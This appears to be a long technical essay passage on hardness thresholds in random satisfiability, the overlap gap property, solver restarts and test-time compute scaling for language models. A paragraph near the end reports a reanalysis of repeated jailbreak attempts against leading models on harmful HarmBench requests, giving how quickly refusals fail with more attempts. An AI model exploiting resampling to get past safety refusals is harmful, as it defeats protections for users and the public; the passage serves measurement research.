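| Focused Metropolis search | N² | 4.22 | 9.7 |
| Survey-inspired decimation | about N log N | 4.2525 | 9.73 to 9.83 |
| Backtracking survey propagation | about N log N | about 4.268 | about 9.9 |
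| Density at which solutions disappear | | 4.2667 | 9.931 |

Focused Metropolis search resembles simulated annealing but flips only variables from violated clauses. The figures for Generalized Unit Clause are proven, while the others come from experiments and extrapolation. Both values for survey-inspired decimation on 4-SAT appear in Marino and colleagues' paper.

The 3-SAT figure for backtracking survey propagation can't be literally correct, because it is slightly above the density at which solutions disappear. Marino and colleagues estimated it by measuring how many clusters were left per unset variable once the formula became easy, then extrapolating linearly to the density where this number would reach zero. The result suggests that the algorithm works almost up to the satisfiability threshold. The 4-SAT estimate comes from the same kind of extrapolation. At the sizes they tried, the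 algorithm found no solutions beyond the rigidity density of 9.883.

A forecaster who measures only one solver could therefore badly misjudge how hard the formulas are. Generalized Unit Clause almost always fails at density 3.5. If it can backtrack and try other values, it becomes a form of DPLL, and Cocco and Monasson calculated in 2001 that its running time is exponential from about density 3 upward, though restarts can reduce the exponent. Yet survey-inspired decimation runs in nearly linear time at density 3.5.

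A threshold can also depend on how long the algorithm runs. Angelini and colleagues ran simulated annealing on 3-SAT for a number of steps proportional to N² and found a threshold of 4.03 to 4.05. With steps proportional to N³, it rose to 4.11. On 4-SAT they also tried N⁴, which brought no further improvement.

They explain this with a separate experiment on formulas with 100,000 variables, in which they tracked how the share of violated clauses changed with running time. Below a critical density, the share fell faster than any fixed power of the running time. Above it, the decline kept slowing, which implies that the time to reach a solution eventually grows faster than any polynomial. The critical density for 3-SAT was again 4.11. Longer runs therefore let simulated annealing solve denser formulas only up to the critical density, and solving formulas beyond it took a different algorithm.

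Neural networks haven't moved these limits so far. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) compared several neural solvers with classical algorithms on satisfiability and graph coloring. On large instances, the neural solvers had much lower thresholds than the classical algorithms, particularly on 4-SAT and coloring with five colors. Focused Metropolis search, a classical algorithm, did best.

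### The wide gap for long clauses

With 3-SAT, the best algorithms come so close to the satisfiability threshold that there may be no gap. The gap is large when clauses have many literals. With k literals per clause, solutions exist up to a density of about 2^k ln 2 clauses per variable, but the best algorithm with a proven guarantee, Coja-Oghlan's Fix, works only up to about 2^k ln k / k. For k = 20, these densities are about 727,000 and 157,000, and the ratio between them grows with k.

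Many researchers conjecture that a density of 2^k ln k / k is the limit for every polynomial-time algorithm, partly because clustering and freezing set in at the same density when k is large. Some well-known methods fail at lower densities. Bresler and Huang cite a proof that DPLL-type algorithms need exponential time above a density of order 2^k/k, where Fix is still fast.

Walksat, one of the most popular local search programs, starts from a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a random violated clause and flips a random variable in it until no clause is violated. In *Walksat stalls well below the satisfiability threshold*, Coja-Oghlan, Haqshenas and Hetterich (2016) proved that above a density of order 2^k (ln k)²/k, its probability of success is exponentially small, even with exponentially many steps, so restarting it any polynomial number of times doesn't help.

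This happens because Walksat drifts away from solutions when it gets near them. Suppose the current assignment violates many clauses but differs from some solution in fewer than a tenth of the variables. If the violated clauses are roughly random, fewer than one flip in ten moves the assignment closer to that solution, and the rest move it further away. This alone doesn't prove failure, because there are exponentially many solutions and Walksat could reach any of them by chance. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues therefore replaced the set of near-solutions with a sparse set of representatives, at most k of which are near any one assignment.

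None of these formulas is reliable for short clauses. For k = 3, 2^k ln k / k is 2.9, but survey propagation works at 4.25. For k = 4, the same formula gives 5.5, but the best algorithms reach about 9.9.

### The overlap gap property

Clustering suggests that search should be hard, but proving it requires a stricter condition, the overlap gap property. Gamarnik defines this property to mean that any two solutions are either closer than some distance ν₁ or farther apart than a larger distance ν₂. For optimization problems, the same definition applies to near-optimal solutions.

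We can see why such a gap appears by counting pairs. Write the density as c × 2^k ln 2, so that solutions disappear near c = 1. An assignment violates a random clause with probability 2^(−k). If two assignments differ in a share x of the variables, and k is large, they almost never violate the same clause. Both therefore satisfy every clause with probability of about 2^(−2cN). The number of such pairs is about 2^(N(1 + h(x))), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). Multiplying the two gives the expected number of pairs of solutions:

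2^(N(1 + h(x) − 2c)).

When c = 0.9, pairs that differ in half the variables have h(x) = 1 and an exponent of 0.2N, so the expected number is huge. For pairs that differ in a tenth of the variables, h(x) is 0.47 and the exponent is −0.33N, so a large formula almost surely has none. Pairs that differ in very few variables can exist, because they often violate the same clauses and so the calculation doesn't apply to them.

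The gap rules out stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. Suppose we replace the clauses of a random formula one at a time with fresh ones, until the final formula is independent of the first, and run the algorithm at every stage. The solutions to the first and last formulas differ in many variables, more than ν₂. A stable algorithm's solution changes only slightly at each stage, so at some stage it must be at an intermediate distance from the first solution. If the gap also holds between solutions of different formulas in the sequence, no such solution exists, so the algorithm must have failed at some stage.

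Many familiar methods are stable, including algorithms that set each variable by looking only at nearby clauses and message-passing methods with a fixed number of rounds. Simulated annealing is stable if the number of passes over the variables stays fixed as N grows, but in Angelini and colleagues' experiments it grew with N, so these proofs didn't apply.

### What the low-degree result rules out

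Counting pairs works only down to half the satisfiability threshold. When c is below 0.5, the exponent above is positive for every x, and solutions can be at any distance from one another. Bresler and Huang reached much lower values of c by proving that certain patterns of distances never occur among sets of many solutions drawn from a sequence of related formulas.

Bresler and Huang used this to set a limit on low-degree polynomials. In this model, an algorithm computes each variable's value from a polynomial whose inputs describe the formula, and the degree is the largest number of inputs it multiplies together in one term. The class includes Fix, and belief and survey propagation with a limited number of rounds. They proved that low-degree polynomials fail above a density of about 4.911 × 2^k ln k / k when k is large. They also showed that such polynomials succeed up to 2^k ln k / k, so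 the true limit for this class lies between these two densities.

The theorem doesn't apply to 3-SAT. By leading terms alone, 4.911 × 2^k ln k / k is below 2^k ln 2 only when clauses have at least 22 literals. For shorter clauses, the bound is at a density where solutions no longer exist. The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms outside the class, such as DPLL with unlimited backtracking.

Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, point out that the usual proofs that low-degree polynomials fail rule out only those with an extremely high success rate. A method that works 99% of the time could escape these bounds. For algorithms that look only at nearby clauses, Bresler and Huang's result is stronger and rules out even a very small probability of success. Li and Schramm report that a 2025 paper by Huang and Sellke extended low-degree bounds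 to constant success probabilities for several other problems, including finding large cliques (groups of mutually connected points) in random networks.

*Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026) describes versions of the method for online algorithms, which must finalize each part of the answer before they receive the rest of the input. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves a limit for stable algorithms without using an overlap gap.

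### Problems that look hard and are easy

XORSAT is the best-known exception. Each constraint fixes whether an odd or even number of its three variables are true. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, every constraint becomes a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For example, adding x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 to x₁ + x₂ + x₄ = 0 gives x₃ + x₄ = 1. Gaussian elimination adds equations in this way to remove variables, and it solves the system in at most about N³ steps.

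Random XORSAT nevertheless has the features that seem to make 3-SAT hard. Its solutions form clusters at densities between about 0.818 and 0.918, and it has an overlap gap. Above that range, there are no solutions. Local search gets stuck, and resolution-based solvers need exponential time to refute large unsatisfiable instances. Gaussian elimination avoids these obstacles because it isn't stable. Changing the right-hand side of one equation can change the values of a large share of the variables.

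Researchers long treated XORSAT as a special case because of its algebra. Li and Schramm then found an overlap gap in a problem without that algebra, the shortest path between two points in a random network. Near-shortest paths either nearly coincide or have almost no links in common. If two of them had half their links in common, they would form a short loop near one end, and random networks have few short loops. The gap means that no stable algorithm can find short paths as reliably as the theorem requires, yet standard algorithms find them quickly. Li and Schramm also constructed a polynomial that succeeds with probability approaching 1, and its degree grows more slowly than log n for a network with n points.

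How much this weakens the theory depends on interpretation. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) argues that shortest path is not a counterexample to low-degree predictions, because they classify the problem as easy. There are other counterexamples. In 2021, Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna gave a polynomial-time method for a problem of separating data points into groups, in a range where low-degree bounds suggest the problem is hard. The method uses lattice reduction, which searches for short combinations of given vectors, and it needs data with almost no noise.

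Clustering alone is even weaker evidence. In the symmetric binary perceptron, the task is to choose N signs so that M random weighted sums all stay within fixed limits. Nearly every solution is isolated from the others, however few constraints there are, but algorithms still find solutions when M/N is small. Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, takes this as a sign that any real barrier must involve more complex structures than clusters.

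### What P versus NP would settle

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026 (Quanta Magazine, "Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture", December 2026).

If P equals NP, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether any formula is satisfiable. It could also find a solution, by fixing the variables one at a time and checking after each choice that the formula is still satisfiable. Whenever a formula had a solution, at any density or clause length, this method would find one in polynomial time. It could still be too slow to use in practice if the running time grew as something like N^100.

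If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some formulas, but a random generator might almost never produce them. Finding large cliques shows a similar gap. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a clique anywhere near the size of the largest in every network. But in random networks where each pair of points has an even chance of a link, a very simple algorithm finds one about half as large as the largest. Richard Karp asked for a better efficient algorithm in 1976, and nobody has found one, but Gamarnik notes that even P ≠ NP isn't known to rule one out.

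For a few problems, such as finding short vectors in certain lattices, researchers have proved that solving random instances would be enough to solve all instances. No such proof exists for random k-SAT. Gamarnik thinks the limits on stable algorithms may well apply to every polynomial-time algorithm for problems like random k-SAT, but considers a proof out of reach for now. Such a proof would have to show that no polynomial-time algorithm finds solutions in a range where they exist, which would prove P ≠ NP.

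## Many short attempts against one long attempt

A solver that makes random choices can take very different amounts of time on the same formula. If some runs finish much sooner than others, abandoning a slow run and starting again may take less time than letting it continue. The time saved depends on how much running times vary and how common the fast runs are. Much the same calculation applies to a language model that can make either many short attempts at a question or one long one.

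### Lucky runs at density 3.5

Cocco and Monasson (2002), in *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions*, ran DPLL on random 3-SAT formulas at density 3.5. Their solver chose variables by the Generalized Unit Clause rule, which rarely leads to backtracking below density 3.003. At 3.5, a typical run took about 2^(0.035N) steps, where each step is one choice of a variable, but a fraction of about 2^(−0.011N) of the runs finished within N steps.

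The equations show that in a typical run, the remaining formula has no solution by the time the solver has set about 18% of the variables. The solver doesn't detect this at once, because contradictions become almost certain only after it has set about 31%. It must then search the whole subtree that starts at the 18% point before it can revise the earlier choices that made the formula unsolvable. In a lucky run, the solver gets through the stretch where contradictions are likely without meeting one. With 1,000 variables, such a run has about 22 one-literal clauses at its peak, and no two of them conflict.

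We can exploit these runs by stopping the solver after N steps, shuffling the variables and clauses, and starting again. It takes about 2^(0.011N) runs on average to get a lucky one, so the total cost is about N × 2^(0.011N). For N = 1,000, a typical single run costs 2^35, or about 3 × 10^10 steps. Restarting costs 1,000 × 2^11, or about 2 × 10^6. (One caption in the paper misprints 0.011 as 0.0011, which would mean about two runs instead of 2,000.)

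These estimates leave out constant factors, but measured times also show that restarts save a lot of time. Cocco and Monasson's *Exponentially hard problems are sometimes polynomial* reports that formulas with 500 variables took about a day to solve without restarts, while formulas with 1,000 variables took 15 minutes on the same computer with restarts.

Restarting takes less compute here because 0.011 is less than 0.035. More generally, suppose a run finishes quickly with probability 2^(−ζN) and a typical run takes 2^(ωN) steps. For large N, restarting takes less compute if ζ is smaller than ω, meaning that quick runs become rare more slowly than typical runs become long. If the share of quick runs had been 2^(−0.05N), a formula with 1,000 variables would have needed 2^50 restarts, and letting the first run continue would have taken much less compute. Cocco and Monasson found that restarting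 reduced compute exponentially at every density between 3.003 and the satisfiability threshold.

Even with restarts, the compute needed grows exponentially. At around 1,000 variables, doubling the compute lets the solver handle formulas with about 29 more variables without restarts and about 80 more with them.

The method also requires running times to vary between runs on the same formula, not just between formulas. Cocco and Monasson checked this by running the solver many times on each of five formulas with 300 variables. Running times on a single formula varied about as much as between formulas, so a formula that took a long time on one run could be quick on the next.

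### Heavy-tailed running times

Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found even wider variation in practical problems. They made backtracking solvers break ties at random and ran them up to 10,000 times on the same instance. One task was to complete a partly filled Latin square, an 11 × 11 grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. The average did not converge as more runs were included, because an occasional extremely long run raised it again.

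A running time T has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks like a power of t:

P(T > t) ≈ C × t^(−a), with a between 0 and 2.

When a is 1 or less, the mean run time is infinite. Gomes and colleagues estimated a at 0.466 for the Latin square and between 0.10 and 0.67 for the other problems they fitted. With a = 0.466, allowing each run ten times as long cuts the share of unfinished runs by a factor of only about three. A real backtracking search must end eventually, so the true mean is finite, but that end is usually too far off to matter.

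Gomes and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to the one for backbones. A few critical variables largely determine the rest, and a run that sets them badly at the start can spend an exponentially long time on variables that don't matter.

Restarts remove the heavy tail because the probability of every short run failing drops exponentially with the number of runs. On a 20 × 20 Latin square with a total budget of 300 backtracks, a single run failed about 70% of the time. Restarting after every 4 backtracks reduced the failure rate to about 0.01%, which implies each of the 75 short runs had about a 12% chance of success.

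### Choosing when to restart

The average compute a restart strategy uses is roughly the cutoff divided by the probability that a run finishes before it. Gomes and colleagues measured both on a planning problem about moving packages by truck and airplane.

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
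| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff, more than 99% of runs fail. Longer runs succeed more often, but not by enough to justify the extra time. With restarts, the solver took 95 seconds on average, compared with 108 minutes for the original version without randomness.

Finding the best cutoff this way means solving the problem many times first. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that a fixed cutoff is optimal if we know the distribution of running times, and they designed a schedule for when we don't. Its run lengths are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Whenever two runs of the same length have finished, a run twice as long follows. The first 15 runs spend 8 units of time on each of the lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8, so whichever length is best gets an equal share. The expected total running time exceeds that of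 the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor, and no other schedule can guarantee much better. But Gomes and colleagues found that the schedule often started too slowly in practice.

Wörz and Lorenz proved in 2021 that restarts help any algorithm whose running times have a long tail. Other algorithms gain much less. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail for Walksat, whose running times usually follow an exponential distribution. A program with exactly that distribution is equally likely to finish in the next second however long it has already run, so restarting it neither helps nor hurts. For probSAT, another local search program, *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) reports an average speed-up of only 1.393. In *Counting-Based Search* (2014), restarts slowed every search method tested on the Market Split Problem.

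### When running again doesn't help

In Marino and colleagues' 4-SAT tests, a second run of backtracking survey propagation solved fewer than 1% of the formulas that the first run had failed to solve. Suppose a program solves half of a set of formulas on its first run. If each run had a 50% chance of solving any given formula, a second run on the failures would raise the total to 75%. If the second run solved only 1% of the failures, the total would rise to only 50.5%. Running the program again on the failures can therefore distinguish these two cases, which look the same after one run per formula.

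Short attempts do even worse on unsatisfiable formulas, because there is no solution for a lucky run to find. If the cutoff is below the length of the shortest resolution proof, the solver will restart forever. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on unsolvable instances either. Cocco, Monasson and colleagues note in *Approximate analysis of search algorithms with "physical" methods* that DPLL with a fixed cutoff can no longer prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Solvers can avoid this by lengthening the cutoff over time, so that some run is eventually long enough.

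### Longer reasoning or more attempts

For a language model, we can treat the length of an attempt as the cutoff. Suppose an attempt of 1,000 tokens solves a question 1% of the time. Ten independent attempts then have a 9.6% chance of at least one success. One attempt of 10,000 tokens uses about the same compute. If we can recognize a correct answer, the long attempt is the better choice when its success rate is above 9.6%. The better choice therefore depends on how steeply the success rate rises with length.

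For some tasks, the chance of success rises very steeply with the length of the attempt. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models a network in two separate pieces and asked which of two points was connected to a starting point. In one version, the model has to guess between a short path and a long one at each of a series of junctions. If it picks the short path half the time, an attempt with room only for short paths gets through 20 junctions about once in a million tries, while a longer attempt can take some of the long paths and still succeed.

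Mirtaheri and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simplified model of reasoning, in which each step looks up the neighbors of one point. If each attempt is shorter than a certain length, the number of attempts that majority voting needs grows exponentially with the number of junctions. A single attempt a little over a third longer than that length almost always succeeds. They found a similar trade-off in experiments with a small transformer trained on the task and with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

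Long sequences of simple steps also favor longer reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared a Gemma 3 model that reasoned before each step with one that answered directly many times and took a majority vote, using about the same number of tokens. Voting improved the results slightly, but far less than reasoning did.

The evidence is more mixed when the extra sequential compute goes into revising a finished answer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with a chain in which the model received one or more of its previous answers and tried again. On competition mathematics and programming, the independent answers did better when both methods generated the same number of solutions.

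Of the three explanations tested for the gap, a lack of exploration appeared to be the main cause. Answers in a chain were more alike than independent ones, and some were word-for-word copies. On one question whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B repeated the same faulty argument in consecutive rounds and answered 147 both times. A fresh attempt, like a restart in DPLL, doesn't carry over the earlier mistake. Applying the same selection method to both approaches didn't close the gap, and with a perfect selector it sometimes widened. Longer input didn't explain the gap either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about 63%.

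However, equal numbers of solutions don't mean equal compute. The models reasoned much more briefly when they could see a previous answer, in some cases for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, matched token budgets instead and got the opposite result. Across five open models and three benchmarks, chains that built on earlier attempts beat parallel voting in 95.6% of configurations. The choice to match solutions or tokens may explain part of the disagreement.

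Whether short or long attempts are more accurate also depends on the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight models and found no method that was always best. On the harder questions, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its short attempts and 48% of its long ones. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 22% and 45%. The models chose these lengths themselves, and a long attempt may be a sign that the model was already struggling, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if we forced R1 to stop early.

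Combining the two approaches can work better than either alone. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Majority voting raised accuracy from 64.3% to 68.7%, levelling off at about ten answers. Accuracy reached 71.4% when several copies answered independently and further copies combined their answers over several rounds. It fell below 64.3% when a single copy repeatedly revised its own answer. The sample had 1,000 questions, so a gap of one or two points could be chance.

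When a budget covers many questions, we can move to a different question after each failure. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) adapted restart theory to this case in *More Bang for the Buck*. Suppose that half the questions have a success rate of 50% and half have a rate of 1%, and we don't know which are which. The first attempt at a new question has a 25.5% chance of success. After three failed attempts, a question is probably hard, and the next attempt has only a 6.6% chance. Meir and colleagues proved that, for any mix of success rates, trying each unsolved question once in turn solves more questions in a given number of attempts than staying with each one until it is solved. Their method needs a way to tell which answers are correct, although it tolerates some errors.

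### What false positives do to the curve

Turning pass@k into accuracy requires a checker that can pick out the correct answer. Majority voting can't do this reliably. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer becomes more likely to win as the number of votes grows, even as pass@k approaches 100%.

Automatic tests are better, but they sometimes accept wrong answers. Let p be the success rate per attempt and f the probability that an attempt is wrong but passes the tests. Suppose that the tests accept every correct answer and that we return the first answer to pass. After up to k attempts, the probability of having returned a correct answer is

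p / (p + f) × [1 − (1 − p − f)^k].

The second factor approaches 1 as k grows, so accuracy approaches p / (p + f). More attempts can't raise accuracy further, because the search has usually stopped at the first answer that passed.

The loss is greatest on hard questions, because almost every attempt is wrong and each wrong attempt could be a false positive. The three Codex exercises described earlier had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If the tests accept 1% of wrong programs, accuracy on these exercises can't exceed 99.9%, 95% and 33%. The table shows the averages. The last column shows the score when a correct program earns 1 point, a faulty one that passes loses 4, and finding no program that passes earns 0.

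| Attempts | Accuracy, perfect tests | Accuracy, 1% of wrong programs pass | Average points, 1% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 63% | 62% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 80% | 74% | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 76% | −0.19 |

The accuracy curves are almost identical up to ten attempts, so an evaluator who stopped there would have little warning of the plateau at 76%. The points peak and then fall because the later attempts go mostly to the hardest exercise, where a program that passes is twice as likely to be wrong as right.

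Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on the same programming exercises. They used the original tests to select programs and a much larger hidden set to check whether those programs were correct. Weaker models produced more false positives, and some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the analysis penalized faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free compute. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, so better tests would raise the maximum accuracy that repeated attempts can reach.

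A sound proof checker has no such ceiling, because it never accepts an invalid proof. Checking an assignment in 3-SAT has no such ceiling either. A checker that wrongly rejects correct answers does less damage. If it rejects half of them at random, the effective success rate falls from p to p/2, so a hard question needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same accuracy.

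## How the spread of hardness in a benchmark shapes its accuracy curve

A benchmark's accuracy curve averages over instances that can vary greatly in difficulty. To isolate the effect of that variation, we can assume a checker that recognizes every correct answer, so that accuracy equals pass@k. The curve then depends only on the instances' success rates.

An instance with success rate p remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.01, the chance of having solved it reaches 10% after about 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and 90% after 229. If p is 0.0001, each of these numbers is about a hundred times larger. With attempts plotted on a log scale, both instances have the same S-curve, but the harder one's is further to the right. In each case, going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes about 22 times as many attempts.

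The benchmark's curve is the average of all these S-curves. Accuracy after k attempts is roughly the share of instances with success rates above 1/k, smoothed somewhat because each S-curve rises gradually. The benchmark's curve is steep where many instances have success rates near 1/k and flat where few do.

### Why the average falls as a power law

Brown and colleagues noticed that the average failure rate in their repeated-sampling experiments followed a power law, falling roughly as k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b is a constant. With b = 0.5, making ten times as many attempts cuts the failure rate by a factor of 3.2, whatever the starting number. This is puzzling because the failure rate on any single instance falls exponentially, which is much faster.

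Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the hardest instances. Let f(p) be the density of success rates, so that f(p) times the width of a narrow band gives the share of instances in that band. Their theorem concerns the shape of f near zero. If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) there, then for large k

average failure after k attempts ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

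where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a true power law in k implies this density near zero.

The proof replaces (1 − p)^k with e^(−pk), which is accurate for the small values of p that matter when k is large. The average failure rate is then the integral of C × p^(b−1) × e^(−pk). Substituting u = pk brings out a factor of k^(−b) and leaves the integral that defines Γ(b).

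For example, the Beta(1/2, 1) distribution has density 1/(2√p), so C and b are both 1/2. Since Γ(1/2) is about 1.772, failure is about 0.886/√k. The average success rate is one third. The table compares a benchmark with this distribution to one where every instance has a success rate of exactly one third.

| Attempts | Failure, every instance at 1/3 | Failure, Beta(1/2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
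| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 2.8% |

In this distribution, the share of instances with a success rate below p is √p, so one instance in ten has a success rate below 0.01. Most of these are still unsolved after 100 attempts, and they account for most of the 8.8% failure rate. The same reasoning works for any exponent of p up to 1. When the number of attempts k is large, the failure rate is between 89% and 100% of the share of instances with success rates below 1/k.

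If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). If they are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, because every instance has at least a 0.05 chance of success on each attempt.

### The evidence from math problems and jailbreaks

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed two sets of earlier results. In one, the Pythia models, a family of small open language models, attempted 128 problems from MATH. In the other, researchers repeatedly tried to get leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. An attempt counted as a success, or jailbreak, if the model complied.

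They fitted a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent b, to the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate once most instances are solved. On MATH, b rose from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest. Halving the fitted quantity therefore takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest. For text jailbreaks, b ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o Mini.

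Llama 3 8B Instruct was the one exception, as its average resistance to repeated attacks fell faster than any power law. The attackers had succeeded on all 159 requests within their budget, so no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the decline. This exception supports the explanation, because if repeated sampling itself produced the power law, this model should have shown one too.

Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted each problem separately and found that the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they estimated pass@k from the number of correct answers to each problem, using a formula that makes the failure rate fall almost exponentially in k whatever the data. The distributions of success rates across problems are better evidence. They had the long tail of low values that the theorem requires, and the exponents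 inferred from them were close to those fitted directly to the curves. The tail can also be used to forecast results at larger budgets.

The theorem describes what happens when nearly every problem is solved, but the Pythia data are often far from that point. For the smallest model, the fitted formula gives only 26% coverage at 10,000 attempts. For the largest, it gives 1.6% at one attempt, 17% at 10, 47% at 100, 73% at 1,000 and 87% at 10,000. With attempts on a log scale, the largest model's curve is S-shaped with a fairly straight middle, so someone who saw only the results from 10 to 1,000 attempts could easily mistake it for a straight line.

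The average failure rate on a finite benchmark can't follow a power law forever either. Among 128 instances drawn from Beta(1/2, 1), the hardest would typically have a success rate of about 1 in 16,000. Well beyond 16,000 attempts, the few hardest instances account for nearly all remaining failures, and the average failure rate falls exponentially. The converse theorem also assumes that no instance has a success rate of zero. If 5% of the instances do, the average failure rate levels off at 5%.

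Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why a benchmark would have the right spread of success rates. Designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty and avoid those that are far too easy or too hard. Researchers may also pay more attention to benchmarks that produce a neat pattern. Neither reason guarantees that a new benchmark will show the same pattern.

### Levi's model and correlated attempts

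Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived a power law from the spread of difficulty across problems. In the model, failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−β). The model also caps pass@k, because some problems may stay unsolved however many attempts are made. Levi fitted it to Brown and colleagues' coding and mathematics results and found β of about 0.35 and α between 2 and 20. These values imply average success rates per attempt of roughly 2% to 15%.

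Levi also showed that much the same curve arises if every instance is equally hard but attempts resemble one another, so that each new attempt adds less than the one before. In one version, the second attempt counts as half an independent attempt, the third as one third, and so on, so a hundred attempts count as only 5.2 independent ones. If every instance has a 30% success rate, the failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−0.36). Levi found almost the same exponent with varied difficulty.

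To test this version, Levi trained a small image model on 400 pictures of clothing and had it reconstruct each picture many times. Errors were correlated across attempts, and the predicted curves fitted well. But Levi measured the correlation by averaging products of errors over all the pictures. Some pictures are harder than others, so this measure would show a correlation even if the attempts at each picture were independent.

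For language models, differences in difficulty between questions explain the results of repeated sampling better than correlation between attempts does, because the software samples each answer to a given question independently. Correlation matters more when a model sees its earlier answers, as in the chains that Gu and colleagues tested.

Levi notes that many other models would produce the same behavior and suggests that difficulty might depend on something like the length of a program. We can work out such a case with random constraint problems, because we know how success rates depend on size.

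### From instance size to accuracy

Suppose that an instance of size N has success rate p = 2^(−cN), and that a benchmark has equally many instances of every size up to M. After k attempts, the model has solved most of the instances with success rates above 1/k, which are those smaller than log₂(k)/c. Accuracy is therefore about

log₂(k) / (cM).

This is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, and each doubling of attempts adds 1/(cM) to accuracy. If c is 0.0115, close to the exponent for DPLL with restarts at density 3.5, and M is 1,000 variables, then cM is 11.5. Each doubling therefore adds 8.7 percentage points, and each tenfold increase adds 29. The table gives the exact averages, along with those for two benchmarks whose formulas are all the same size.

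| Attempts | Sizes spread evenly up to 1,000 | All 500 variables | All 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 37% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 65% | 85% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 90% | over 99% | 29% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |

When formula sizes are evenly spread, successive tenfold increases in attempts add 24, 28 and 25 points before the curve flattens near 100%. When every formula has 1,000 variables, an evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts would see almost no progress, even though accuracy reaches 97% at 10,000. All three columns use the same solver and hardness exponent.

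Spreading formula sizes evenly makes the density of success rates proportional to 1/p, down to the success rate on the largest formula. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this density doesn't ultimately lead to a power law. Once the solver can handle the largest formulas, the failure rate falls exponentially.

Now suppose that the compute an instance needs grows polynomially with its size N, in proportion to N². A budget one hundredth of what the largest instance needs is enough for instances up to a tenth of the largest size. If sizes are spread evenly, accuracy at that budget is 10%. It rises to 32% with ten times the compute and to 100% with a hundred times, so the curve bends upward on a log-x chart. A forecaster who extended the rise from 10% to 32% in a straight line would predict 53% for the next tenfold increase.

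This curve becomes straight if the benchmark's instance sizes are spread evenly in their logarithm, with as many instances between 20 and 40 as between 200 and 400. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the largest solvable size by 3.2 and makes the same number of additional instances solvable. If sizes run from 19 to 1,000, accuracy rises 29 points per tenfold increase, the same slope as in the exponential case.

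The two straight lines imply very different compute requirements for larger problems. Suppose a compute budget is just enough to solve instances of size 1,000. Solving instances of size 2,000 takes four times as much compute if the compute needed grows quadratically with size, and about 2,900 times as much if it grows exponentially with c = 0.0115.

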